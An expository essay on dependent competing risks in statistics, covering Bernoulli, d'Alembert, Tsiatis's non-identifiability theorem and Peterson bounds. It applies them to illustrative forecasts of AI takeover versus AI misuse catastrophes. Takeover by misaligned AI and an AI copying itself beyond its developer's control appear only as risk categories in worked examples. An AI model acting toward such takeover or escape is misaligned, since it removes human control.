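# Non-identifiability of dependent competing risks and what it means for AI risk estimates

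## Competing causes and the risk each would pose alone

Competing risks are causes that can each end the same process, so once one of them does, we can't observe what the others would have done. A cancer patient may die of a heart attack before the cancer can kill, and a pump may seize before it corrodes through. The statistical theory developed in medicine, insurance and engineering, but it also applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 21% chance and a catastrophe from AI misuse a 21% chance. What would the chance of takeover be if the world prevented misuse?

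A takeover is a catastrophe in which misaligned AI systems, meaning those with goals their developers did not intend, seize lasting control from humans. A misuse catastrophe is one that people use AI to cause, for example by engineering a pandemic or staging a coup. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a faction could use AI systems to stage a coup and then lose control of them. The forecaster has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, because the theory assumes that every failure belongs to exactly one type, as Lindqvist (2006) explains in *Competing Risks*.

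Under those definitions, the forecast is about which event happens first. By some fixed date, there is a 21% chance that takeover has happened first, a 21% chance that a misuse catastrophe has happened first, and a 58% chance that neither has happened. These figures are illustrative.

After an irreversible catastrophe of either kind, nobody observes what the other cause would have done. If an engineered pandemic destroys the civilisation that was building advanced AI, no one learns whether its AI systems would have taken over ten years later. If AI systems take control for good, no one learns whether a government or cult would have caused a disaster two years later. If the world recovers from a misuse disaster, an AI takeover can still happen and be observed, but the 21% covers only misuse disasters that are irreversible. So a low figure for one cause is ambiguous. Van Baardewijk, Garmo and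 colleagues (2013) point out in *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* that an event may rarely appear in the data because it is unlikely in itself, or because something else usually happens first.

### Latent times, crude risk and net risk

Statisticians usually describe this situation with latent times. The latent time of a cause is the time at which it would strike if it were the only cause at work. Write $T_1$ for the latent time of takeover and $T_2$ for that of a misuse catastrophe. Either may lie far beyond the forecaster's date, or never arrive at all. What an observer sees is the first failure, meaning the earliest terminal event together with its time and its cause:

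$$T = \min(T_1, T_2), \qquad C = 1 \text{ if } T_1 < T_2, \quad C = 2 \text{ if } T_2 < T_1.$$

The larger of the two latent times never enters the record.

Let the forecast run up to a date $\tau$. The crude risk of takeover, which medical papers also call its cumulative incidence, is the probability that takeover strikes first by then, with both causes at work. The net risk of takeover is the probability that it strikes by then if misuse were removed and nothing else changed. In symbols,

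$$F_1(\tau) = P(T_1 \le \tau,\ T_1 < T_2), \qquad G_1(\tau) = P(T_1 \le \tau).$$

The forecaster has supplied $F_1(\tau) = 0.21$, the matching $F_2(\tau) = 0.21$ for misuse, and the 0.58 left over, which is the probability that both latent times lie beyond $\tau$. The opening question asks for $G_1(\tau)$. The two risks of takeover differ by a single term:

$$G_1(\tau) = F_1(\tau) + P(T_2 < T_1 \le \tau).$$

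That last term is the probability that misuse strikes first and takeover would have followed before the date. It lies entirely inside the futures that the misuse catastrophe cut short, and the forecast contains no information on how those futures would have continued. (The probability of takeover given that misuse is observed not to have struck, the conditional risk, is a different number again.)

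The net risk of an event can be much higher than the proportion of people in whom it is observed. Birnbaum (1979), in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, a report for the US National Center for Health Statistics, describes an artificial study in which patients either develop a certain condition or drop out. The condition becomes more likely as the study goes on, while dropping out is equally likely at any time. If nobody could drop out, every patient would develop the condition before the study ended, so its net risk is 100%. Yet the investigators observe it in only a third of the patients, because the other two thirds drop out before it would have appeared. Birnbaum can calculate the net risk only because the example specifies the latent times. An investigator who had only the patient records could calculate just the observed proportion.

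The same distinction applies to rates. A hazard is the rate at which an event strikes at a given moment among cases that are still exposed to it, and the two kinds of hazard differ in who counts as exposed:

$$\lambda_1(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t+\Delta,\ C=1 \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}, \qquad h_1(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T_1 < t+\Delta \mid T_1 \ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

The first, $\lambda_1$, is the cause-specific hazard, the rate of takeover among worlds that no catastrophe has yet struck. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes such hazards as momentary forces that draw a patient out of the initial state towards one outcome or another. With enough records of first failures, one can estimate $\lambda_1$ by counting the cases still intact at each moment and the number that takeover strikes next. The second, $h_1$, is the marginal hazard, the rate at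 which takeover would strike if it acted alone. Its denominator includes worlds that misuse has already ended, and nobody can observe when takeover would have struck them.

Some statisticians dislike latent times because they are unobservable and therefore hypothetical. *Understanding competing risks* repeats this complaint and expresses doubt that latent times help answer the questions researchers start from. The complaint is a good reason to leave them out when one needs only crude risks, but a weaker one for the forecaster, whose question is already about a hypothetical world.

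### Bernoulli's smallpox calculation

The question predates the terms now used for it. In 1760 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris heard a memoir by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli on inoculation, which meant deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox to make them immune. The procedure killed some of them, and Bernoulli wanted to weigh those deaths against how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox. Death records could not be used to measure this directly because, as Birnbaum puts it, there was no way of telling how long someone who died of smallpox would otherwise have lived.

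Bernoulli and Blower (2004), in *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, give most of the memoir in English with a modern commentary, and the calculation is easy to follow. Bernoulli took a life table, a list of how many people out of a starting group are still alive at each age, which the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up for the city of Breslau. Halley's table did not separate smallpox from other deaths. Bernoulli split them with two assumptions: each year smallpox attacks one in eight of those who have not yet had it, and it kills one in eight of those it attacks. From these it follows that, of $\ell$ people alive at age $x$, the number who have never had smallpox is

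$$\frac{8\,\ell}{7e^{x/8} + 1}.$$

An eighth of that group catches the disease in a year and an eighth of those die, which gives the smallpox deaths at each age. All remaining deaths belong to other diseases. A few rows of the result:

| Age | Alive, with smallpox | Smallpox deaths in the preceding year | Other deaths in the preceding year | Alive, without smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | – | – | 1,300 |
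| 1 | 1,000 | 17.1 | 283 | 1,017.1 |
| 2 | 855 | 12.4 | 133 | 881.8 |
| 5 | 732 | 7.0 | 21 | 779.8 |
| 10 | 661 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 728.4 |
| 20 | 598 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 678.2 |

The last column shows what Bernoulli wanted to know, which was how many people would be alive at each age without smallpox. In the second year of life, for example, about 1,017 children would start the year instead of 1,000, because 17 more would have reached their first birthday. Other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000 in the real table. Bernoulli assumed they would kill the same proportion of the 1,017, which gives 135.3 deaths and leaves 881.8 children alive at age two. Repeating this calculation for later years, he found that 644 people would be alive at 25, compared with 565 in the real table, and that the average life would be 29 years and 9 months instead of 26 years and 7 months.

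The result depends on the step from 133 to 135.3, which Bernoulli justified by declaring deaths from other diseases "undoubtedly proportional to the number who live to this age". He assumed that the children saved from smallpox would die of other causes at the ordinary rate. If all 17 had instead been sickly and would have died of something else within the year, 867 children would have reached the age of two, and most of the gain in that row would disappear. The Breslau registers would be the same under either assumption, because smallpox actually killed those 17 children.

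Bernoulli's memoir offers something like a defence of the assumption that smallpox deaths are independent of other deaths. He argued that a patient's constitution matters less to the outcome than the malignancy of the epidemic, since some epidemics killed over a third of those they attacked and others one in forty. If smallpox kills regardless of constitution, the children it kills would otherwise have died of other causes at the ordinary rate. But differences between epidemics are weak evidence for the assumption, because it concerns which children die within any one epidemic. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, identify independence as the model's key assumption and cite recent evidence that it needs modification.

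The introduction of vaccination in 1796 came close to being the experiment. The Glasgow physician Robert Watt found that smallpox deaths there had fallen as expected but that overall child mortality had not. He published the result in 1813 in an appendix to his *Treatise on the history, nature, and treatment of chincough* (whooping cough), and suggested that measles had become deadlier among children who had escaped smallpox. Rigby's *On the Improbability of Measles Being Influenced by Vaccination* objected in 1814 that Norwich had suffered its worst measles mortality for many years in 1810, when hardly any of the city's poor had been vaccinated and many of the infected children had probably just had smallpox. One epidemic in one town does not refute Watt, but it shows that before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because mortality from other diseases also varies from year to year.

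### Deleted causes and broken machines

Bernoulli's method works only for infections that leave survivors immune. His critic Jean d'Alembert found a more general one and got it into print in 1761, five years before the Academy published Bernoulli's memoir. At each age, divide the deaths from the unwanted cause by the number of people alive. This gives what is now called the cause-specific hazard. Then subtract it from the total death rate and recompute survival with what remains. If $S(t)$ is the share surviving all causes to time $t$, the share that would survive with cause 2 deleted is

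$$S(t)\,\exp\!\left(\int_0^t \lambda_2(u)\,du\right).$$

The formula leaves $\lambda_1$ unchanged. It therefore relies on Bernoulli's assumption that cause 1 would occur at the same rate if it were the only cause as it does among survivors of both causes.

Official statisticians still publish such tables. The National Vital Statistics System's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) covers 33 causes. *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how many years of life Italians would gain if a given cause disappeared, and states that this requires assuming the causes are independent. Insurers who write policies on married couples have long assumed that the two spouses' lifetimes are independent. Birnbaum says that insurers knew this was unrealistic, because people who live together face many of the same hazards,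 and that actuarial theory did little about it.

Engineers met the problem in machines that can break in several ways. When a device fails as soon as its weakest component does, the log records how long that component lasted but not how much longer the others would have lasted, which an engineer needs to know before paying to strengthen one part. Sometimes the independence assumption is plainly wrong. Lindqvist gives the example of a maintenance crew that replaces a part before it can fail. The replacement is the competing cause, and the crew times it by looking for signs of trouble. Lindqvist notes that treating replacement and failure as independent implies that parts would fail at the same rate without maintenance.

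The forecaster can also use d'Alembert's formula. Suppose the cause-specific hazards of takeover and misuse are equal throughout the period, which fits the two figures of 21%. A 58% chance of escaping both means a total accumulated hazard of $-\ln 0.58 \approx 0.545$, half of it from misuse. Removing that half raises the chance of escape to $0.58 \times e^{0.272} \approx 0.76$, so the net risk of takeover is about 24%. This implies that in roughly one in seven of the cases where misuse came first, a takeover would have happened before the date without it. The estimate assumes that a world spared a misuse catastrophe faces takeover at the ordinary rate, just as Bernoulli assumed children spared smallpox would face measles. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that no record of first failures, however long, can confirm this assumption.

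## Why first failures cannot reveal the separate risks

No forecaster will ever have a long record of AI catastrophes, because there is only one world and an irreversible catastrophe would prevent us from recording any more. Tsiatis avoided this kind of problem by assuming that the crude risks are known exactly, as they would be to someone who had observed an unlimited number of worlds like ours and recorded when the first catastrophe struck each one and which kind it was. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the exact distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. The crude risks are identified almost by definition, but Tsiatis proved, using only elementary calculus, that the net risks are not.

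### What a perfect record fixes

The proof starts from the joint survival function of the two latent times,

$$H(t_1, t_2) = P(T_1 > t_1,\ T_2 > t_2).$$

We can picture $H$ as the height of a landscape over a map, with $t_1$ (for takeover) running east and $t_2$ (for misuse) running north. Along the southern edge, where $t_2 = 0$, the height is $H(t, 0) = P(T_1 > t)$, the chance of no takeover by $t$ if takeover were the only risk. Subtracting this height from one gives the net risk of takeover, which is what the forecaster wants. The western edge gives the same for misuse. On the diagonal, where $t_1 = t_2 = t$, the height is $S(t)$, the chance that neither catastrophe has happened by $t$.

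Tsiatis describes the record with crude survival functions,

$$Q_j(t) = P(T > t,\ C = j),$$

the probability that a world is intact at $t$ and later falls to cause $j$. They contain the same information as the crude risks, since $Q_1(t)$ falls by exactly as much as $F_1(t)$ rises. Theorem 1 connects them to the landscape. If $H$ has continuous partial derivatives, then

$$Q_1'(t) = \left.\frac{\partial H}{\partial t_1}\right|_{t_1 = t_2 = t},$$

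and likewise for cause 2.

To see why, take a short interval from $t$ to $t+h$. The drop in $Q_1$ over this interval is the probability that takeover strikes within it and that the latent time of misuse is later still. This probability is at most the chance that $T_1$ falls in the interval and $T_2$ exceeds $t$, which is $H(t,t) - H(t+h,t)$. It is at least the chance that $T_1$ falls in the interval and $T_2$ exceeds some later date $t+k$, where $k$ is larger than $h$. That chance is $H(t,t+k) - H(t+h,t+k)$. Divide all three quantities by $h$ and let $h$ shrink to zero:

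$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial t_1}(t,\,t+k)\ \le\ -Q_1'(t)\ \le\ -\frac{\partial H}{\partial t_1}(t,\,t).$$

The inequalities hold for every positive $k$. As $k$ goes to zero, the left side approaches the right side because the derivative is continuous, so $-Q_1'(t)$, which lies between them, must equal their common limit.

A perfect record therefore gives only the landscape's height and slopes along the diagonal. Two landscapes that agree in a thin strip around the diagonal produce identical records, even if their edges have different heights. Birnbaum locates the missing information in a triangle on the same map, where misuse comes first and takeover would have followed by $t$. The probability of this triangle, $P(T_2 < T_1 \le t)$, is the difference between net risk and crude risk, and it is needed to calculate the height of the southern edge from the record.

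### An independent twin for every record

The slopes on the diagonal give no evidence of whether the latent times are dependent. By Theorem 2, for any crude functions, some pair of independent latent times reproduces them exactly.

Tsiatis constructs the pair explicitly. Give each cause the hazard

$$r_j(t) = \frac{-Q_j'(t)}{Q_1(t) + Q_2(t)},$$

and let the two latent times be independent, with survival functions $H_j^*(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t r_j(u)\,du\right)$. Two things need checking. One is the chance of no catastrophe. The hazards add up to minus the derivative of $\log(Q_1 + Q_2)$, and $Q_1 + Q_2$ starts at 1, so

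$$H_1^*(t)\,H_2^*(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \big(r_1(u) + r_2(u)\big)\,du\right) = Q_1(t) + Q_2(t),$$

as it should be. The other is the split between causes. By Theorem 1, the new crude function for takeover has slope $-r_1(t)\,H_1^*(t)\,H_2^*(t)$. Substituting the definition of $r_1$ and the line above turns this into $Q_1'(t)$, the slope in the original record. The same steps work for misuse, and for any number of causes.

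(Tsiatis was writing about mortality, where everyone dies of something in the end and $Q_1 + Q_2$ equals $S$. If some worlds never suffer either catastrophe, $S$ replaces the sum and the argument goes through unchanged.)

The hazard $r_j$ is the cause-specific hazard $\lambda_j$, and $H_1^*$ is the curve that d'Alembert's formula gives when one deletes misuse. So d'Alembert's formula returns the independent twin of any data, whether or not the causes are independent. Lindqvist adds that this twin is the only independent model that fits the data. Infinitely many dependent models also fit the same data.

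Some independent model always agrees with the data, so good agreement is no evidence that the risks are independent. Tsiatis directed this result at the common practice of assuming independence, estimating the net survival curves, using them to compute the crude ones, and being satisfied when these agreed with the data. Poor agreement could still mean that a researcher had chosen the wrong type of curve.

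The theorem needs its smoothness assumption. Crowder (2000), in *Characterizations of Competing Risks in Terms of Independent‐Risks Proxy Models*, describes it as prevailing wisdom that even an arbitrarily large sample cannot settle whether causes are independent, but notes an exception "under certain circumstances". For example, suppose time is discrete, and both catastrophes could strike only at midnight on New Year's Eve. If the latent times were independent and both had some chance of falling on a given New Year's Eve, they would sometimes coincide. A long record with many catastrophes of each kind on that date, but never both at once, would refute independence. Rounding dates to the nearest year doesn't make this test possible, because the actual times can still differ within the year.

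### Which hazard one can estimate

A record of first failures can't show whether the causes are dependent. Even if the latent times are in fact independent, dependent ones would have produced the same record, so a forecaster who correctly assumes independence can't confirm the assumption from the record. Short statements of the theorem often obscure this by including dependence as a condition, which isn't part of the theorem. Lo and Wilke (2022), in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, write that "when risks are dependent, the competing risks model is not nonparametrically identifiable". A reader could take this to mean that one should first check whether the causes are dependent and worry only if they are.

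Later in their paper, Lo and Wilke state the theorem without the misleading condition. They also cite a 2014 result by Wang that two dependent models with different strengths of dependence and different net risks can generate the same data. A forecaster who rejected independence on other grounds would therefore still be unable to determine a net risk from the data.

We can still learn about the separate causes from first failures. The data identify the cause-specific hazards and anything that can be computed from them, including the crude risks. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj give a medical example in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*. They followed 5,983 Danish patients who had left hospital alive after a heart attack. Over two to four years, 536 died suddenly of cardiovascular disease, 725 died of it less suddenly, and 398 died of something else. From these records they could estimate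 that ten more years of age doubled the rate of death from other causes but raised the rate of sudden cardiovascular death by only about half. Neither estimate requires an assumption about how the causes depend on each other.

They could not estimate how many of the 536 would soon have died of something else. That depends on the marginal hazards, which are not identified. D'Alembert's formula works whenever each marginal hazard equals the corresponding cause-specific hazard, a condition slightly weaker than full independence. But Andersen and colleagues note that this condition cannot be verified from the data either.

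Rodríguez (2005), in the lecture notes *Competing Risks*, sorts the questions a researcher might ask by whether the data can answer them. Women who use an intrauterine contraceptive device may stop because they become pregnant, because the body expels the device, or because a doctor removes it. A researcher can find out which characteristics go with a higher rate of expulsion, but not whether women prone to expulsion are also prone to accidental pregnancy. Estimating how long women would keep the device if expulsion never happened requires assuming that the risks are independent, which amounts to assuming an answer to that second question.

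Fitting a specific formula for the joint distribution looks like a way out, and in a sense it works. Rodríguez considers

$$H(t_1,t_2) = \exp\left\{1 - \alpha_1 t_1 - \alpha_2 t_2 - e^{\alpha_{12}(\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2)}\right\},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures the dependence between the two latent times. The cause-specific hazards are $\alpha_j\left(1 + \alpha_{12}\,e^{\alpha_{12}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)t}\right)$, so one can estimate all three parameters from first failures. A statistical package would print a value for $\alpha_{12}$ with a standard error, and it would be tempting to report that value as the measured association between the causes. But the independent twin has the same hazards and contains the same $\alpha_{12}$, which in that model affects only how high the hazards start and how quickly they rise with time. Reading it as an association depends entirely on having chosen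 the dependent formula.

One might expect the theorem to have made researchers warier of assuming independence. According to Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, it led much empirical work to adopt the assumption. Analysts had to assume something, and first failures would never contradict independence. The trouble is that first failures wouldn't contradict many other assumptions either. (The theorem also ignores any further information about individual cases, and Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give conditions under which such information restores identification.)

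### How far off the independence calculation can be

Tsiatis illustrated the theorem with the joint survival function

$$H(t_1,t_2) = \exp(-\lambda t_1 - \mu t_2 - \delta t_1 t_2),$$

chosen for simplicity rather than to describe any real pair of diseases. Setting $t_2 = 0$ gives a true net survival from cause 1 of $e^{-\lambda t}$, so cause 1 acting alone would strike at the constant rate $\lambda$. Theorem 1 gives a cause-specific hazard of $\lambda + \delta t$, which rises with time. An analyst who assumes independence would take the rising hazard at face value and calculate a net survival of $e^{-\lambda t - \delta t^2/2}$.

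With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the true net survival from cause 1 at time 10 is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, but the independence calculation gives $e^{-2}$, or 14%. For cause 2, the true figure is 14% and the calculated one is 5%. The analyst could not detect these errors from the record. Before rounding, the two calculated figures multiply to exactly the proportion that survives both causes to time 10, about 0.7%.

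The error arises because individuals who would escape cause 2 for a long time tend to be those whom cause 1 would strike early. Those still under observation at time 10 have all escaped cause 2 so far, and this selection raises their rate of failure from cause 1 to 0.3, three times the rate in the whole population. This negative dependence makes the independence calculation overstate the net risk. The formula cannot represent positive dependence. Gumbel (1960), in *Bivariate Exponential Distributions*, found that the correlation in this family is never positive and never falls below −0.40. With $\delta = 0.02$, the example is at that lower limit.

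Tsiatis also plotted the curves for $\delta = 0.1$, which is a slip, since no pair of latent times has that joint distribution. A joint distribution must have a density that is nowhere negative, and here the density is the mixed second derivative

$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial t_1\,\partial t_2} = \big[(\lambda + \delta t_2)(\mu + \delta t_1) - \delta\big]\,H(t_1,t_2).$$

The joint density at the origin equals $\lambda\mu - \delta$, so $\delta$ must not exceed $\lambda\mu = 0.02$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a probability of −5% that both latent times fall within the first unit of time. Birnbaum repeated the example with the added restriction that $\delta$ be less than $\lambda\mu$. Equality is also valid, because the density is then zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. The error affects one of the two illustrations but neither theorem.

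Tsiatis concluded that treating competing risks realistically would require studying the biology more closely than latent times alone allow. As an example, he quoted the biostatistician Chin Long Chiang's question of whether people with a certain heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia.

### Cox, Rose and the "identifiability crisis"

The statistician David Cox pointed out the problem for two causes in 1959, before Tsiatis, and discussed it again in 1962, which is why Heckman and Taber call the result the Cox–Tsiatis theorem. Lindqvist credits Tsiatis with the general case of any number of causes. Berman had shown in 1963 that the crude risks do determine the net ones if the latent times are independent.

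David Rose was working on the same problem at about the same time as Tsiatis. In August 1974 he gave a talk in St. Louis called "Dependent competing risks", with apparently similar results. Tsiatis's paper came out of a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, and at the end Tsiatis thanks the statistician Herbert David for news of Rose's talk. Birnbaum cites Rose's 1973 thesis and takes from it an example that goes further than Tsiatis's in one respect.

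Rose starts with two independent latent times, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability is spread evenly over a square map. He or she then divides a small square in the corner where $t_1$ is small and $t_2$ is large into quarters, and moves all the probability from two diagonally opposite quarters into the other two. This makes the latent times dependent, but every row and column of the map keeps its total, so each time has the same distribution as before. The record of first failures also stays the same, because cause 1 still comes first everywhere in that corner, and the distribution of its times there is unchanged.

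So even someone who knew both net risks at every date and had a perfect record could not work out how the latent times are related. Crowder made this point in general terms in 1991. According to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012), Crowder described the situation as "even worse than previously described" and spoke of an "identifiability crisis in competing risks analysis". Rose's example is not a problem for a forecaster who only wants the net risk of takeover, because the rearrangement leaves the net risks unchanged. The problem for that forecaster is that models with different net risks can produce the same record.

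### Four models behind one forecast

We can represent the forecast as 100 equally likely worlds. Takeover comes first in 21, misuse comes first in 21, and neither happens in 58. The four models below all produce these counts, but they differ in how many of the 21 misuse-first worlds would later have had a takeover before the forecaster's date.

| Model | Misuse-first worlds, out of 21, in which takeover would have followed | Net risk of takeover |
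|---|---|---|
| Takeover never follows | 0 | 21% |
| Independence | about 3 | 24% |
| Half of worlds fragile | 9 | 30% |
| Each catastrophe close behind the other | 21 | 42% |

Takeover might never follow if the two catastrophes need opposite conditions. For example, suppose people can cause a catastrophe with AI only if it reliably obeys them, and takeover requires AI that doesn't. Worlds prone to misuse would then be safe from takeover, so preventing misuse would leave the risk of takeover at 21%.

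Independence with equal hazards gives $1 - \sqrt{0.58}$, the 24% already found with d'Alembert's formula.

In the fragile-worlds model, 50 of the 100 worlds are safe from both catastrophes. The other 50 are fragile, perhaps because their governments are weak or their AI developers careless. In a fragile world, each catastrophe has a 60% chance of having its latent time before the date, independently of the other. Both latent times fall before the date in 18 of the fragile worlds, only takeover's in 12, only misuse's in another 12, and neither in 8. If the two latent times have the same distribution, takeover comes first in 9 of the 18 worlds and misuse in the other 9. That gives $12 + 9 = 21$ worlds with takeover first, 21 with misuse first, and $8 + 50 = 58$ with neither, which matches the forecast. If misuse were prevented, takeover would also happen by the date in the 9 worlds where it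 would have come second. It would then happen in $21 + 9 = 30$ of the 100 worlds, so its net risk is 30%.

The latent times in this model are independent within the fragile worlds and within the safe ones, but not across all 100. Among the 30 worlds in which misuse would occur by the date if it were the only risk, the same is true of takeover in 18, or 60%, compared with 30% of all worlds. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is could therefore be wrong to use the independence formula, even if they believe that neither catastrophe makes the other more likely.

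The dates of the catastrophes don't rule out the fragile-worlds model. Fragile worlds fail early and leave the safe ones behind, so catastrophes should become rarer over time unless the danger inside fragile worlds grows. If the record shows constant cause-specific hazards, the fragile-worlds model reproduces it exactly when each hazard inside the fragile worlds rises to about 3.6 times its starting value by the forecaster's date. Someone who expects AI systems to become much more capable over the period may find this rise plausible. Someone else may not, and they can't settle their disagreement using the record of first failures.

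The last model in the table gives the highest net risk of takeover, 42%. It assumes that whichever catastrophe strikes first, the other would have followed halfway through the time left before the forecaster's date, so all 21 misuse-first worlds would also have suffered a takeover by that date. 21% and 42% are the ends of the range given by bounds that the statistician Arthur Peterson derived in the 1970s. *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) shows how to construct latent times that reach either end.

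Bedford and Meilijson also prove that, given the record, the net risk of one cause does not constrain the net risk of the other. For example, takeover might always soon follow misuse, because the systems that people misuse would have escaped their control anyway, while misuse would never follow takeover. Takeover would then have a net risk of 42% and misuse 21%, although the forecaster gave both the same chance of coming first.

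## Deciding what "absent misuse" means

The four models give different values for the net risk of takeover, but someone who asks for "takeover risk absent misuse" may want a different quantity. The phrase can be read in at least three ways, and each gives a different answer in the fragile-worlds model, where half of all worlds are prone to both catastrophes and the rest to neither.

| Reading | Question | Answer |
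|---|---|---|
| Crude | How likely is takeover to come first, with misuse still possible? | 21 of 100 worlds, or 21% |
| Conditional | How likely is takeover by the date, if we learn that no misuse catastrophe struck by then? | 21 of 79 worlds, or 27% |
| Net | How likely is takeover by the date, if someone prevented misuse and nothing else changed? | 30 of 100 worlds, or 30% |

On the crude reading, misuse can still happen but the forecaster leaves it out of the count, which is fine if the aim is to report the two catastrophes separately.

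To get the conditional risk, we discard the 21 worlds where misuse came first and count takeovers among the other 79. This is the right number for a bet on takeover that both sides agree to call off if a misuse catastrophe comes first (leaving aside how the winner would collect). It depends only on the crude risks:

$$\frac{F_1(\tau)}{1 - F_2(\tau)} = \frac{0.21}{0.79} \approx 0.27.$$

So the conditional risk is 27% in all four models, although the net risk ranges from 21% to 42%. The forecast already contains the conditional risk, but using it as an estimate of the net risk assumes that takeover would have followed in 27% of the misuse-first worlds, or between five and six of the 21. Data on first failures don't support that assumption.

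### Observing no misuse and preventing it

The conditional and net risks differ because the absence of a misuse catastrophe is evidence about whether our world is fragile, unless someone ensured that absence. All 21 misuse-first worlds are fragile. Discarding them leaves 79 worlds, 29 of them fragile, so learning that no misuse catastrophe occurred lowers the chance that our world is fragile from 50% to 37%. Preventing misuse leaves that chance at 50%, because the worlds it saves are still fragile.

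The rescued worlds are unusually dangerous. Takeover would have followed in 9 of the 21, or 43%, compared with 27% of the other 79. The net risk is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of worlds:

$$0.79 \times \frac{21}{79} + 0.21 \times \frac{9}{21} = 0.30.$$

The same distinction matters if the forecaster's date passes without either catastrophe, because this is weaker evidence of safety when someone has been preventing misuse. If nobody has intervened, 58 worlds are intact and 8 of them are fragile, so the chance that ours is fragile has fallen to 14%. If someone has prevented misuse throughout, 70 worlds are intact and 20 are fragile, so the chance is 29%.

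### Naming the intervention

Net risk assumes that misuse disappears and nothing else changes. In practice, preventing misuse would require specific measures, and most of the available ones would also affect the risk of takeover. The effect sizes below are invented and illustrate how much the choice of measure can matter.

Biodefence, such as better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks, comes closest to the definition because it acts on pandemics without changing AI, but it doesn't prevent coups. Suppose that half of misuse catastrophes would be pandemics and that no world faces both kinds. Biodefence then prevents the misuse catastrophe in half of the nine worlds where takeover would have come second, and the risk of takeover rises from 21% to 25.5%, rather than to 30%. The rise might be smaller, since a misaligned AI system could also use a pathogen to seize control.

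A ban on open release would stop developers from publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run. This would make it harder for people who wanted to remove a model's safeguards to get a model. The ban could reduce the risk of takeover, because fewer copies would run unsupervised. It could also increase that risk, because outside researchers would lose the chance to examine models for misalignment. If the ban prevented all misuse but the lost research led to takeover in 7 of the 70 worlds that would otherwise have stayed intact, the risk of takeover would be 37%.

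Tight control of model weights guards them against theft and might also stop an AI system from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Removing misuse alone would raise the risk of takeover from 21% in the original forecast to 30%. But if tight control prevented all misuse and also a third of takeovers, the risk would be 20%.

Let $g$ be the intervention and $T_1^g$ the latent time of takeover once $g$ is in place. If $g$ prevents all misuse, the risk of takeover under $g$ is $P(T_1^g \le \tau)$. This equals the net risk $P(T_1 \le \tau)$ if $g$ leaves the latent time of takeover unchanged. Otherwise, even the full joint distribution of the original latent times is not enough to calculate the risk under $g$, which can fall outside the range of 21% to 42%, as the example of weight control shows.

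"Misuse risk absent takeover" is ambiguous in the same ways. The forecast is symmetric, so the three readings again give 21%, 27% and 30% in the fragile-worlds model. But takeover could be absent for several reasons, and each would affect misuse differently.

If AI systems are aligned, the effect on misuse depends on which goals their developers intend them to have. If the systems do whatever a user asks, the leader of a coup has a more dependable tool, and the risk of misuse could exceed 30%. If they refuse harmful requests, the risk could be much lower.

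AI might instead be too weak to take over. Forecasters usually learn this as a fact about AI rather than anyone making it true, so it is also evidence about misuse. A weak system gives less help to someone designing a pathogen. But designing a pathogen may take less ability than overpowering every government, so misuse could remain likely even if AI can't take over.

Or governments might have stopped AI development. People would still have the existing models and might find further harmful uses for them, so the risk of misuse would depend on how capable AI was when development stopped. A forecaster could give a different figure for each of these cases without being inconsistent.

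### The case against estimating net risk

Some statisticians think nobody should estimate net risks, or at least not in the usual way. In *Biometrics* in 1978, Prentice, Kalbfleisch and Peterson argued that latent times rest on unwarranted assumptions, cannot be identified and lack a physical interpretation. They proposed using cause-specific hazards instead.

A commenter on the blog Statistical Horizons points out that the latent time of takeover belongs to an imaginary world without misuse, while the latent time of misuse belongs to a different imaginary world without takeover. No single world contains both times, so it isn't obvious what their joint distribution describes. The commenter suggests giving it meaning by finding enough background facts to make the two times independent once we know those facts, then averaging over them. The fragile-worlds model does this with a single background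 fact.

Prentice and colleagues also objected, as van Baardewijk and colleagues report, that two diseases may share biochemical pathways, so that nothing could remove one without affecting the other. Takeover and AI misuse may be linked in this way because both require capable AI. An intervention that kept AI weak would reduce both.

Medical researchers often estimate the probability of death from one cause as if the other hazards were zero. Andersen and colleagues object that the result has no interpretation in the population studied, where all the causes are at work. They do allow hypothetical calculations as a kind of sensitivity analysis, such as asking how long people would live if cardiovascular mortality between the ages of 40 and 60 were halved and mortality from other causes stayed the same.

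The forecaster can similarly halve the cause-specific hazard of misuse and leave that of takeover unchanged, which gives a 22% chance that takeover comes first and an 11% chance that misuse does. Halving the hazard is more realistic than abolishing misuse, but it still relies on an assumption about dependence. In the fragile-worlds model, the cause-specific hazard of takeover would rise, because more fragile worlds would escape misuse and remain exposed to takeover.

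*Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* (Andersen and Keiding, 2012) proposes three principles for choosing quantities that are meaningful in practice. One is to "stick to this world", which counts against net risk. Another is not to condition on the future, which counts against the conditional reading, since nobody knows today whether a misuse catastrophe will happen before the forecaster's date. Of the three readings, only the crude risk satisfies both principles.

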